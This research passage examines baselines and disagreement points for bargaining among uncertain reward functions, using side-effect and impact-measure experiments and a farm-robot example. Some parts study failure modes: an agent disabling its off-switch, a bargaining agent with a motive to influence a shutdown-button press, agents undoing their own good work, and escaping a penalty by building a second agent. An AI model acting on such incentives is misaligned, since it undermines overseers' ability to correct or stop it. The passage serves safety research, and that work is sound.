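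Under a stricter definition of inaction, nobody ever switches the agent on. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest starting the AI with a signal that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is then the world in which the signal fails. This can differ from a world with an idle agent, because people behave differently when they think a machine is doing the work. If the farm robot had never arrived, its operators might have looked after the crops by hand, for a value of 1 under R1 and 6 under R2. With (1, 6) as the disagreement point, the bargain is a lottery that picks C with probability 79% and B (natural predators only) with probability 21%.

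Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal to switch the robot on failed, people would probably try again. This makes "never switched on" circular as a disagreement point. If the operators would restart the robot the next morning, the value of "never switched on" includes the results of the robot's policy, which it has not chosen yet.

### Interference with changes the agent did not cause

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but it penalises the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes equally long whether or not the agent knocks the plate off the belt. They trained agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of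 baseline and distance measure, using the best β for each. They scaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

One of the distance measures was relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states compared with the baseline. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent cannot reach any state where it is uneaten. Agents using this measure therefore took the plate off the belt and scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. They scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline, and an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

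Turner and colleagues found the same fault with a different measure, called attainable utility preservation. It penalises an action a in state s by

$$\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

where Q<sub>i</sub> is the highest total reward the agent could still collect under an auxiliary reward function i, and ∅ is the no-op. They used 30 auxiliary functions, drawn at random, and tested the agent in five small worlds. In one of them a pallet moves towards a person. The agent with the starting-state baseline went out of its way to block the pallet, while the agent with the stepwise baseline left it alone and passed the other four tests as well.

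Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later formally defined this fault in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An added reward creates an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more of it than the default policy does when the task reward is removed. They rewarded agents for staying able to do other tasks in the future. Without a baseline, an agent that used a neural network to estimate this reward interfered with the sushi in 64% of episodes. When they counted only future tasks that would still have been possible under the default policy, the figure fell to 5%.

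### Offsetting and delayed effects

The inaction baseline has a different fault, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good work. In another test from the 2018 paper, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would otherwise destroy it. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Several versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. The inaction baseline failed in the same way in Turner and colleagues' version of the test.

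The stepwise baseline avoids this by penalizing each action only once, but it handles delayed harm poorly. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version, in which a car accelerates towards a crossing. Once the car is moving, running the red light and hitting a pedestrian is the default, so the penalty gives the car no reason to brake.

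| Baseline | Leaves others' changes alone | Keeps its own good results | Stops harm it has set in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction from the start | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | no |

Closing the door is a useful kind of offsetting, and a baseline that rules out all offsetting would rule it out too. Vika's solution is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every moment in which the task remains done, so that it loses reward if it puts the vase back. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of reaching the rewarded state. They add that some tasks have no finished state to reward, and that an agent still receiving reward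 has a reason to resist being switched off.

Later work has not settled on one baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares the same three baselines and adopts the stepwise one, penalising only harmful changes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps Turner and colleagues' comparison with a baseline action but extends it to arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts the penalty's strength while the agent runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Marklund and colleagues simulate the world without the agent from the start, since they want a standard for judging agents rather than a penalty for training them.

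### Which faults carry over to a bargain

Unlike a penalty, which reduces reward for any distance from the baseline, a disagreement point doesn't draw the agent back towards its baseline. The disagreement point is a fixed list of numbers, one for each candidate reward function, and the Nash product rises whenever a candidate improves on its own number.

Offsetting therefore mostly disappears. Putting the vase back on the belt would lower the gain of any candidate that rewards an intact vase, and would help only a candidate that rewards a broken one. Two other faults that Lindner and colleagues describe disappear for the same reason. A penalty discourages an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even when it could do so at no cost. A penalty also leads the agent to do nothing in systems like the weather, where small movements have large, unpredictable consequences, because nearly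 every action counts as a major disturbance. Such changes affect a bargain only if some candidate values them.

Interference does carry over if the disagreement point is the frozen starting state. Suppose a frost is coming that will lower the farm's health by 9 points whatever the robot does. If the disagreement point is a simulated run of inaction, R2's disagreement value falls by 9, as does the value of every policy under R2, and the robot still picks C. If the disagreement value stays frozen at 0, C is worth −2 under R2 and B is worth 1. The bargain becomes B with probability 83% and C with probability 17%, so the robot gives up most of its spraying to make up for a frost it did not cause. If the frost costs 12 points, no policy reaches R2's disagreement value, and the bargain has no solution.

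Simulating inaction avoids this problem, but only on average. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a visitor who knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not get in the visitor's way in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other nine. A candidate that counts intact vases has a disagreement value of 0.9. A policy of guarding the vase from the visitor and then breaking it one time in ten is also worth 0.9, so this candidate's disagreement value does not rule that policy out. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the agent with what would have happened on that particular occasion, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

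Delayed harm is worse in a stepwise bargain than under a stepwise penalty. Suppose the robot has started a timer that will spray the whole farm tomorrow. Doing nothing now leads to A (spraying everything), so the new disagreement point is (10, −1000). Only A gives R1 as much as 10, so the rules of the bargain forbid the robot to stop the timer. In the shopping example, the agent had no reason to close the door under a penalty, but the penalty didn't forbid it. If the disagreement point had stayed at (0, 0), the robot would have stopped the timer and chosen C. A robot could also start the timer on purpose, much as *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that an agent can escape any stepwise penalty by building a second agent.

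In a comment on Vika's post, Armstrong also objected that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, so an agent may give up reward to restrict its own later choices. Suppose an auxiliary reward function rewards standing on a red button. An agent that walks past the button without meaning to stand on it still incurs a penalty, because its ability to reach the button changes along the way. It avoids most of this penalty if it can first disable its ability to turn towards the button. The other two baselines have the same problem when the penalty depends on the best the agent could do, since anything that limits its options then changes the penalty. A disagreement point computed once at the start from a simulated idle run avoids the problem, because the value of that run doesn't depend on the agent's options.

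### When doing nothing is harmful

Now suppose the farm needs constant attention and would be lost if the robot did nothing, an outcome R2 scores at −800. R1 still scores inaction at 0, because no insects die. The disagreement point becomes (0, −800), and the robot chooses A with probability 6.7% and C otherwise. Expected farm health falls from 7 to about −61.

This happens because R2 now gains 807 at C and R1 gains only 4, so R1 has about 200 times the weight of R2. With inaction at (0, 0), R1 had less than twice the weight. R2 has less influence now because it is the candidate that cares about losing the farm. The gamble also raises the Nash product only slightly, from 56.8 to 57.1.

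The lottery also causes a practical problem. If the robot draws A and then recalculates the bargain before it starts spraying, the new bargain will again give A a 6.7% chance, and the robot will draw again. The same happens if it draws C. To avoid this, the robot has to bargain once, over complete policies, and keep to the result.

A small risk of disaster does not make the robot gamble. If an idle robot loses the farm with some probability and otherwise leaves it at 0, the bargain stays at C until that probability reaches about 83%. The robot also does not gamble if inaction is equally terrible under both candidates. With a disagreement point of (−800, −800), it picks C. For any disagreement point this distant, the choice depends on the ratio of the two distances. A designer can be confident in the inaction point only if inaction is tolerable under every candidate.

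Side-effect researchers had less reason to worry about a bad default. Krakovna and colleagues write in the 2020 paper that the baseline stands for what happens by default, which need not be safe. The agent did not cause a bad default and should not be penalized for it. That is reasonable for a penalty, which is meant to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's. In a bargain, the default also sets the weights, so a bad default changes what the agent does. Marklund and colleagues expect the world without an agent to be fairly good, because people have spent a long time improving it, and they call the exceptions contrived. This is plausible for a new agent, but much less so for a robot that has run the farm for ten years, after the operators have sold their tools.

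### Systems that cannot safely stop

Some systems are dangerous as soon as they stop acting. Lindner and colleagues describe a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Going back to the starting state does not help if the AI took over from a human driver when the car was already moving. The 2018 paper describes a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment causes a crash. The stepwise penalty would not discourage the car from spilling coffee inside, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. If a crash were the disagreement point in a bargain, the candidate that scores it worst would lose most of its influence, and that candidate is likely to be the one that represents safety.

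The obvious fix is to replace literal inaction with a modest policy that keeps things under control. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but note that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a safe policy, but warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. Marklund and colleagues mention Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to use an agent that always hands the decision to a human as the reference. On the farm, calling the operators back could restore the earlier (1, 6), and with it a mixture of B and C.

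The default can also vary with the situation. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of AI agents, a contract specifies the safe default for each history of events. The operator cannot change the default after seeing the price, since they could then pick whichever one made the agent look cheapest. A designer who tries several definitions of inaction and keeps the one that produces a favourite policy is manipulating the default in much the same way.

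Taking inaction as the disagreement point does not make an agent willing to stop. In one of Turner and colleagues' five worlds, an off-switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. An agent penalized only for losses in its abilities disabled the switch, since staying on did not reduce them. The full version, which penalized gains as well as losses, did not disable it. A bargain resembles the losses-only version. If a working robot gives higher expected reward than inaction under every candidate reward function, then disabling the switch also raises expected reward under every candidate.

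Adding a bargainer that wants the agent to obey a shutdown button can still leave the agent with a reason to influence whether someone presses it. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* considers an agent that acts, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. One bargainer cares about the task and the other about shutting down when asked. In one version, the agent multiplies the two bargainers' values within each outcome and then averages the products. Giving the second bargainer a value of zero whenever the agent ignores a press makes the product zero, so the agent does shut down. But before anyone presses the button, the agent has a reason to make a press more or less likely unless the expected product is the same either way. Averaging before multiplying leaves a similar problem, because if the second bargainer values an obeyed press and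 no press equally, the agent can do better on the task by preventing the press.

### The case for and against inaction

Inaction has advantages as a disagreement point where it is tolerable. Because it is an actual outcome, a designer can simulate it once and score that run under every candidate. This avoids searching for each candidate's best or worst policy, a process that could exploit errors in a learned reward function. It is also easy to explain to the people affected that, whichever candidate turns out to be right, they should expect to do at least as well as if the robot had stayed idle. Marklund and colleagues similarly divide benefit from harm at the value of deploying no agent, but they average over what people might want, while the bargain makes the comparison under each candidate separately.

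The simulation needs a model of what happens when the agent is idle, and a working agent may have little experience of that. In the 2020 experiments, the agents estimated it from the no-ops they had tried and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had not tried one. In those small worlds, this worked about as well as an exact model. On a farm that needs constant attention, the same assumption would replace −800 with 0. The error would help in this case, because the robot would then choose C, but nobody should rely on a disagreement point that is safe only when the model is wrong.

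A more serious objection is that this disagreement point makes the bargain too conservative. The improbable third candidate that made the hard minimum select inaction has the same effect here, whatever its credence, because every other policy scores below inaction under that candidate. Adding candidates to avoid leaving out something people value therefore raises the risk that one of them rules out everything except inaction.

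## Current behaviour as the disagreement point

The status-quo point is the value of the agent's current behaviour under each reward function. It relies on the fact that a robot that cannot safely stand idle can often safely carry on as before. In the farm example, the current routine is worth 1 under R1 (insects killed) and 8 under R2 (the health of the farm).

With (1, 8) as the disagreement point, a lottery that picks C (targeted spraying) with probability q and B (natural predators only) otherwise has gains of 4q − 1 under R1 and 2 − 3q under R2. Their product peaks at q = 11/24, so the robot chooses B with probability 54% and C with probability 46%. The expected values are 1.83 and 8.63, slightly better than the old routine under both candidates. With inaction as the disagreement point, the robot chose C with certainty. That choice is ruled out here because, under R2, it would leave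 the farm's health one point below its current level.

### Four kinds of current behaviour

"Current behaviour" can mean several things:

- The deployed routine is the policy the agent follows now, under present conditions.
- Behaviour in training is what the agent did while its designers were collecting evidence about the reward function, under the conditions of that time.
- A demonstrator's policy is how a person does the task. Designers usually know it only from a limited number of recorded examples.
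- A reference model is the version of a language model from which further training starts. Developers penalise the model for drifting away from it.

On the farm, the first three could easily differ. Suppose the training seasons were mild, so the same routine left the farm's health at 9, and the operators managed only 6 when they tended the crops by hand.

| Source of the disagreement point | Values | Chance of C | Expected R1 | Expected R2 |
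|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators working by hand | (1, 6) | 79% | 3.17 | 7.63 |
| Routine, present conditions | (1, 8) | 46% | 1.83 | 8.63 |
| Routine, mild training seasons | (1, 9) | 29% | 1.17 | 9.13 |

The higher the recorded behaviour scores under R2, the less the robot sprays. If the recorded health had been 9.5, the bargain would have no solution, because no policy that scores 1 under R1 scores more than 9.25 under R2. Weather or a small sample of demonstrations can produce such a record. A designer who wants to use old behaviour should therefore simulate it under present conditions instead of copying its old scores.

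### The inverse reward design experiment

An appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* contains an early direct test of reference points among sampled reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, but only in the situations the designer had in mind. In the test, a robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer forgets that lava exists, and the training maps contain none, but about 5% of each test map is lava. Reward functions that penalise lava and those that ignore it produce the same behaviour in training, so the robot samples candidates that score lava differently. It then chooses a route by the minimum rule, not the Nash product.

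This rule depends on where each candidate's zero lies. Adding a constant to every feature of the world changes no decision when the robot averages over the candidates, but it can change the decision when the robot takes the minimum. For example, with two actions, subtracting the second action's features from both makes the second worth 0 under every candidate. The robot then takes the first action only if its lowest value is above 0, which means it must be worth more than the second under every candidate.

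The same thing happens in the farm example if the robot has to choose between B and C without a lottery. When B is the zero, C is worth 4 under R1 and −3 under R2, so the minimum rule picks B. When C is the zero, B is worth −4 under R1 and 3 under R2, so the rule picks C. In both cases, the policy used as the zero wins. Since the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary, the researchers call this undesirable and conclude that "rewards need a reference point".

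They compared three offsets, each of which they subtracted from a candidate's reward:

- The initial state: every candidate gives the starting state a value of 0. A robot whose candidates disagree strongly then tends to stay where it is.
- Training feature counts: every candidate gives a value of 0 to the average features that the robot would have met by following the designer's reward function in training. An unsure robot then tries to reproduce its training behaviour.
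- The log normaliser: each candidate's offset is the logarithm of the sum of e<sup>reward</sup> over all possible routes. This corrects for how much reward is available under that candidate.

Written out, the last offset for a candidate with feature weights w<sub>i</sub> is

$$c_i = \log \int_\xi e^{\,w_i^\top \phi(\xi)}\, d\xi$$

where ξ is a route and φ(ξ) its features. Subtracting c<sub>i</sub> turns the reward of a route into the log probability that a noisy planner with those weights would take it.

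The training feature counts performed best. The researchers think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps. Even with lava on the map, the robot could usually find a route much like the ones it had taken in training. They expect the right choice of offset to depend on the situation.

That caveat is important because this was a preliminary comparison to select a planning method for the main experiment. Whether the minimum was taken separately at every step or once for the whole route also mattered more than the offset. Taking it at every step worked much better, probably because a single sampled candidate no longer had to be the worst case for every type of terrain at once. The experiment also measured how often the robot drove into lava, which favours cautious planning. According to the paper's discussion, a robot planning this way would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too.

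Only two of the three offsets could serve as the disagreement point in a Nash bargain. The robot can produce both the initial state and the training behaviour, so other policies can improve on them. The log normaliser is at least as high as the best available value when the number of routes is finite. On the farm, it is about 10.0 for R1 and 10.2 for R2. No policy reaches both values, so every policy has a negative gain under some candidate and the bargain has no solution.

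### Regret relative to a demonstrator

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, put the demonstrator's policy in the role of the reference point. Their robot watches a demonstration, infers a probability distribution over reward functions, and then chooses a policy by

$$\max_\pi\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

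The second term, the conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst outcomes. With α = 0.95, these are the worst 5%. The number λ sets the balance between average performance and caution. For ψ, the designer can use the policy's value V<sub>R</sub>(π) under each reward function R, or its margin over the demonstrator E:

$$\psi(\pi, R) = V_R(\pi) - V_R(E)$$

This is the baseline-regret version, and the margin is exactly what a bargain calls a gain.

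The choice of disagreement point changes what a cautious robot does. Brown and colleagues built a small grid with red and white squares and an exit in the bottom right corner. The single demonstration kept to white squares and left by the exit, which suggests that red is worse than white but not by how much. It did not cover the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the resulting distribution and compared two robots at λ = 0, the most cautious setting. The baseline-regret robot avoided red completely. Relative to a demonstrator who never touched red, a shortcut looks worst under the reward functions that penalise red. The robot that used plain values took a shortcut through one red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too and the detour crosses more of them.

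At λ = 1, the demonstrator's value is the same for every policy and drops out of the objective, so the reference point matters only to the extent that the robot is cautious. The baseline also doesn't force the robot to imitate the demonstrator. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that where the distribution over rewards makes it very likely that some states are good or bad, the robot can do better than the demonstrator by visiting good states more and bad ones less. Where the rewards are uncertain, it copies the demonstrator.

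On the farm, with the routine as the demonstration and equal credences, λ = 0 gives B with probability 57% and C with probability 43%, compared with 54% and 46% under the Nash bargain. The reference point therefore matters far more here than the choice between the two rules. But once λ exceeds 6/7, the baseline-regret robot switches to C and accepts a loss of one point under R2, which the bargain would never allow. The baseline-regret rule still needs a common scale, because the margins are in each candidate's own units.

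### Reference models in language-model training

Developers usually begin with a model that has learned from example answers, and then train it further to earn reward. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) follows the usual practice of taking the first model as the reference and using a coefficient β to limit how far the new policy moves from it. This looks like a status-quo point, but it works differently. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) gives the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards:

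$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \lambda_i r_i(x,y)\Bigr)$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, and λ<sub>i</sub> the weight on reward function r<sub>i</sub>. Adding 100 to one reward function multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor for every answer, so the policy does not change. The formula contains no starting value for each reward function, so none of them has a veto.

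Suppose a reference policy chooses B and C equally often, for expected values of 2 under R1 and 8.5 under R2. With equal weights and β = 0.5, the formula raises the chance of C to 73%. R1's expected value rises to 2.92, but R2's falls from 8.5 to 7.81. The reference policy limits how much behaviour can change, regardless of which reward function gains or loses. To get what Garrido-Merchán calls a per-agent fallback, a developer would have to score the reference policy's answers under each reward function and subtract the averages.

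*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to a bargain. It transforms each reward before adding them up, so that an answer scores well only if it does well on every reward. Models trained this way gave answers with more even rewards than models trained on the plain sum. The Nash product has a similar effect, since a large gain for one candidate cannot make up for a zero gain for another.

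An anchor to past behaviour and a disagreement point protect against different things. Suppose the two farm candidates, R1 and R2, wrongly value an untested chemical at 5 and 12 respectively. The chemical beats the routine under both, so the bargain chooses it, however unlike the routine it is. Using current behaviour as the disagreement point therefore does not protect against a Goodhart effect that all candidates share. An anchor would keep the robot closer to its past behaviour, so a designer may want to use both.

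### Bargaining over each update

Developers can also bargain during training, over every change to a network's parameters. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, proposed this for networks that learn several tasks at once and called the method Nash-MTL. Each task i has a gradient g<sub>i</sub>, the direction of parameter change that improves it fastest. The tasks bargain over an update Δθ of limited length, and the disagreement point is to make no update. For a small update, task i gains about g<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>Δθ, so the method maximises

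$$\sum_i \log\bigl(g_i^\top \Delta\theta\bigr)$$

The solution is a weighted sum of the gradients, in which each task's weight is 1 divided by its gain. In *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023) added unequal bargaining power, which changes the weight to p<sub>i</sub> divided by the gain. This is the same weight as in any other Nash bargain, with p<sub>i</sub> in place of the credence. They tune the p<sub>i</sub> to help one main task. A developer who does not know which reward function is right has no main task to tune for, and would have to use credences.

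If two equally strong gradients point in similar directions, both tasks gain almost as much as they would alone. If the angle between them is 170 degrees, the bargaining solution is the direction halfway between them, and each task gains only about 9% of what it would alone. When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no small update helps both tasks, so the solution is to make no update. With more tasks, the same happens wherever some weighted average of the gradients is zero, which is called Pareto stationarity.

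Nash-MTL did well in its first tests. Navon and colleagues trained one network to predict several properties of molecules on a benchmark, and measured how much worse it was than separate networks for each property. The shared network was 178% worse on average when trained by adding up the losses, and 62% worse with Nash-MTL. With a much simpler method that ignores the scale of each loss, it was 78% worse. So most of Nash-MTL's advantage over adding up the losses may come from scale invariance, and less from how the bargain divides the gains.

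### Nash-MTL with GRPO

Lu and Jiang also ran their mathematics experiments with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. For Nash-MTL, they computed a separate GRPO gradient for each objective at every step, solved approximately for the bargaining weights, and updated the model with the weighted sum. They considered an objective to suffer interference if it fell from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range while another objective improved.

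Under GRPO, Nash-MTL failed this test on both versions of the small Qwen2.5 model, where it hurt accuracy. Nearly all the other methods also failed, including the plain weighted sum. On a small Qwen3 model, only one of the ten methods interfered with accuracy. These results come from single training runs, but they match those without GRPO. The model apparently mattered much more than whether the method used bargaining.

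A separate test on following instructions, which did not use GRPO, casts more doubt on whether a fallback of "no update" protects every objective. One of its three objectives rewarded answers for length up to 150 words. The score on that objective started at about 0.75 and, over three runs with Nash-MTL, ended at 0.63 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.31. With the plain weighted sum, it ended at 0.72 and varied far less.

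This can happen because the method estimates gradients from sampled answers and its updates are not infinitely small. With exact gradients, every sufficiently small update would improve every objective. Since the disagreement point resets at every step, the method has no mechanism for reversing an accidental loss in an objective. Conflict between the gradients does not seem to be the main cause, since Lu and Jiang found that the gradients of different objectives mostly pointed in unrelated or slightly similar directions, even in settings where accuracy fell.

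One of the rewards also changed during training, because an answer counted as concise if it was shorter than the average of all answers so far. A model could therefore keep earning this reward only by writing ever shorter answers. With the plain weighted sum, one model's answers shrank from 989 to 113 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

A fixed disagreement point would at least record where training began. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* computes each objective's disagreement level once, at the end of its competitive phase, and measures all later progress from there. An objective that has gained a lot can then lose some of that gain, but the optimiser can still detect when it is close to its original level. This seems the better design for an agent with uncertain rewards, since designers are likely to care whether a candidate reward function has lost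 out since deployment rather than in the last step.

### How vetoes multiply

The status-quo point gives every candidate a veto over changes that would leave it worse off than today. If a change helps each of ten candidates independently with probability one half, it helps all ten with probability 1/2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024. With twenty candidates, the probability is about one in a million. As with the inaction point, a candidate's veto does not depend on its credence.

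The agent has a better chance of finding an improvement if it can combine changes. Suppose one change to the farm routine adds 3 under R1 and costs 1 under R2, and another does the reverse. Neither change alone is an improvement under both, but choosing between them by coin toss adds 1 on average under each. Now suppose there are n possible changes and K candidates, and each change is equally likely to help or to harm each candidate by the same amount. The probability that some lottery over the changes helps every candidate equals the probability of at least K heads in n + K − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With ten candidates, this is 1/1,024 for a single change, as before, one half for ten changes, and 97% for twenty.

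This is another reason to bargain once over complete policies instead of voting on each change separately. However, the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the routine hasn't already been improved. People have usually been improving a routine for years and have already made the changes that everyone would welcome.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, describe the same problem in training language models for several preferences at once. They argue that methods designed to avoid conflict, or to improve every objective at each step, can stop too early, at what they call a risk-averse equilibrium. The gradients cancel there, but most objectives could still gain a great deal if one lost a little. Better policies may lie across a "valley" where one objective has to get worse for a while.

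Their remedy, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, reduces the penalty for harming an objective when the others benefit. For each choice the model makes, they estimate the advantage A<sub>k</sub>, which is how much better than expected the choice is for objective k. They then compute S<sub>k</sub>, the weighted total advantage for all the other objectives. If A<sub>k</sub> is negative and S<sub>k</sub> is not, they multiply A<sub>k</sub> by

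$$m_k = \frac{2}{1 + e^{S_k/\tau}}$$

This factor is 1 when the others gain nothing and falls towards 0 as they gain more. The temperature τ sets how quickly it falls.

With helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives, a language model judge gave the method an average score of 7.49, compared with 7.03 for a competitor that looks for updates good for every objective. The standard deviation across answers was large, at about 2.5. When Tan and colleagues removed the lenient factor, rewards levelled off lower, which supports their claim that some leniency helps, at least for those objectives. None of the competitors was a Nash bargain, so the result bears on bargaining only indirectly. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, strict methods failed in different ways. The one from *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* never learned the mathematics task on one small model, while another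 moved a long way and lost 42 percentage points of accuracy from its peak.

Leniency is hard to recommend for candidate reward functions, because the factor depends on how much the others gain and not on how much the objective loses. On the farm, switching from C to A (spraying everything) gains 6 under R1 and loses 1,007 under R2. At τ = 0.05, the setting with the best average in Tan and colleagues' comparison, a gain of 6 shrinks R2's loss to almost nothing, and the update favours A. Real training would rescale these numbers, but the factor still wouldn't depend on the size of the loss. The loss also isn't guaranteed to be temporary, because their convergence theorem shows that the lenient updates eventually converge, not that objectives recover from earlier losses.

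### Routines that are already efficient

The farm robot could improve on its routine because the routine lay inside the frontier. If a routine is efficient, bargaining returns the routine itself, as with any disagreement point on the frontier. This is fine for a robot that already follows C. But efficiency only means that no change does better under one candidate reward function without doing worse under another, so a bad routine can also be efficient, and bargaining would keep it.

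Suppose the robot's current routine is to spray everything with probability 10% and to follow C otherwise. This routine scores 4.6 under R1 and −93.7 under R2. Dropping the full spraying would raise R2 (farm health) by 100.7 points and lower R1 (dead insects) by 0.6. But if the routine is the disagreement point, this change is not allowed, because R1 would fall below its disagreement value. If the disagreement point were instead inaction, at (0, 0), the same robot would choose C.

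Even if evidence cut R1's credence from 50% to 1%, R1 would keep its veto. The routine would stay the same until R1's credence reached exactly zero or someone invented a policy that was better under both candidates. A status-quo bargain that updates its disagreement point also stops changing the routine once the routine is efficient. After one round, the farm robot's new routine is the lottery between B and C, worth 1.83 and 8.63. That lottery is efficient, so a second round changes nothing. The robot's final behaviour therefore depends on the routine it had before the first round, so anyone who can alter that routine beforehand can influence the result.

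If even one candidate ranks the routine above everything else, the agent cannot depart from it, and some ways of learning reward functions make such a candidate likely. Inverse reinforcement learning, the method Brown and colleagues use, looks for reward functions that explain the demonstrated behaviour, and the best explanations are often those under which that behaviour was already optimal. Brown and colleagues allowed for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. When they assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator, even the robot that used plain values copied every demonstrated action. A designer who uses the same demonstrations to find the candidates and to set the disagreement point may get an agent that can only imitate.

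## The worst outcome as the disagreement point

If an agent's current routine is already efficient, using it as the disagreement point leaves nothing to bargain over. The worst-outcome point instead uses each candidate's lowest value, so almost every policy is a gain for every candidate. Bargaining then rarely stalls, but the chosen policy can depend on a terrible policy that the agent would never follow.

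### Three versions of the point

Designers can look for the lowest values in three different sets:

- All policies: each entry is a candidate's minimum over everything the agent could do.
- Efficient policies: each entry is a candidate's minimum over the frontier. In multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several conflicting goals, this is the nadir point.
- The candidates' favourite policies: the designer finds the best policy for each candidate, and each entry is the lowest value that a candidate gives to any policy on this short list. This is the pseudo-nadir point.

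On the farm, all three versions give (0, −1000). The 0 is the score of B (natural predators only) under R1, and the −1000 is the score of A (spraying everything) under R2. No policy in the table gets both scores, so the robot could not produce this outcome.

Terms for the worst outcome are not consistent. *ParetoChat* (2026) defines the nadir over efficient solutions only, while *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) uses the same word for the worst values over all solutions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the term "anti-utopia point" and allow either set. It helps to check which set a formula uses before borrowing it, because the choice of set can determine which policy is selected.

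Another name comes from *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* by Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023), who study how to choose fairly among equally good solutions to an optimisation problem. In one of their examples, a school has three free places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. The school can admit the twins and one other applicant, or the three applicants who aren't twins. The two commercial programs they tried always returned the solution without the twins.

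Demeulemeester and colleagues would like to choose among optimal solutions by bargaining, but the right disagreement point is unclear, and there may be no real solution that is worse for everyone. They instead use the dystopia point, which gives each person their lowest value over the optimal solutions. In the school example, nobody gets a place at this point, which no optimal solution allows. Bargaining from it still gives every applicant a 60% chance of admission, because the five chances always add up to 3 and their product is highest when they are equal.

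### Why the bargain rarely stalls

Every candidate can improve on this disagreement point unless it gives every policy in the set the same value. Demeulemeester and colleagues leave such parties out of the product. The nadir also doesn't rule out any efficient policy. In *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest*, Mogami and Tanabe (2026) look at searches that keep only efficient solutions better than a reference point, and note that these searches keep the whole frontier when the reference point is worse than the nadir.

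An improbable candidate that gave 0 to inaction and −1 to everything else stopped the farm robot from doing anything when inaction was the disagreement point. If the worst outcome is the disagreement point instead, the same candidate, at a credence of 1%, makes the robot stand idle with a probability of only about 2.5%.

Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, used this disagreement point to train one policy for several groups of people. They learned a reward function for each group and subtracted from each answer's reward the lowest reward that any answer to the same prompt could get. They chose the minimum because it is easy to compute and keeps the result independent of each reward function's scale.

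The first example suits the method. Half of the users give three answers the values 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 0.9 and 1, where 0.9 stands for any value slightly below 1. A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons gives all three answers the same reward, because each one wins half of its comparisons. The choice among them is therefore random and worth about 0.63 on average. Bargaining with each group's minimum as the disagreement point selects the middle answer, which is worth 0.9 to everyone.

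### Finding the lowest values

To find the minimum over all policies, the designer trains one extra agent per candidate to make that candidate's value as low as possible. To find the pseudo-nadir, the designer searches for the policy with the highest value under each candidate, then scores each of these policies under every candidate.

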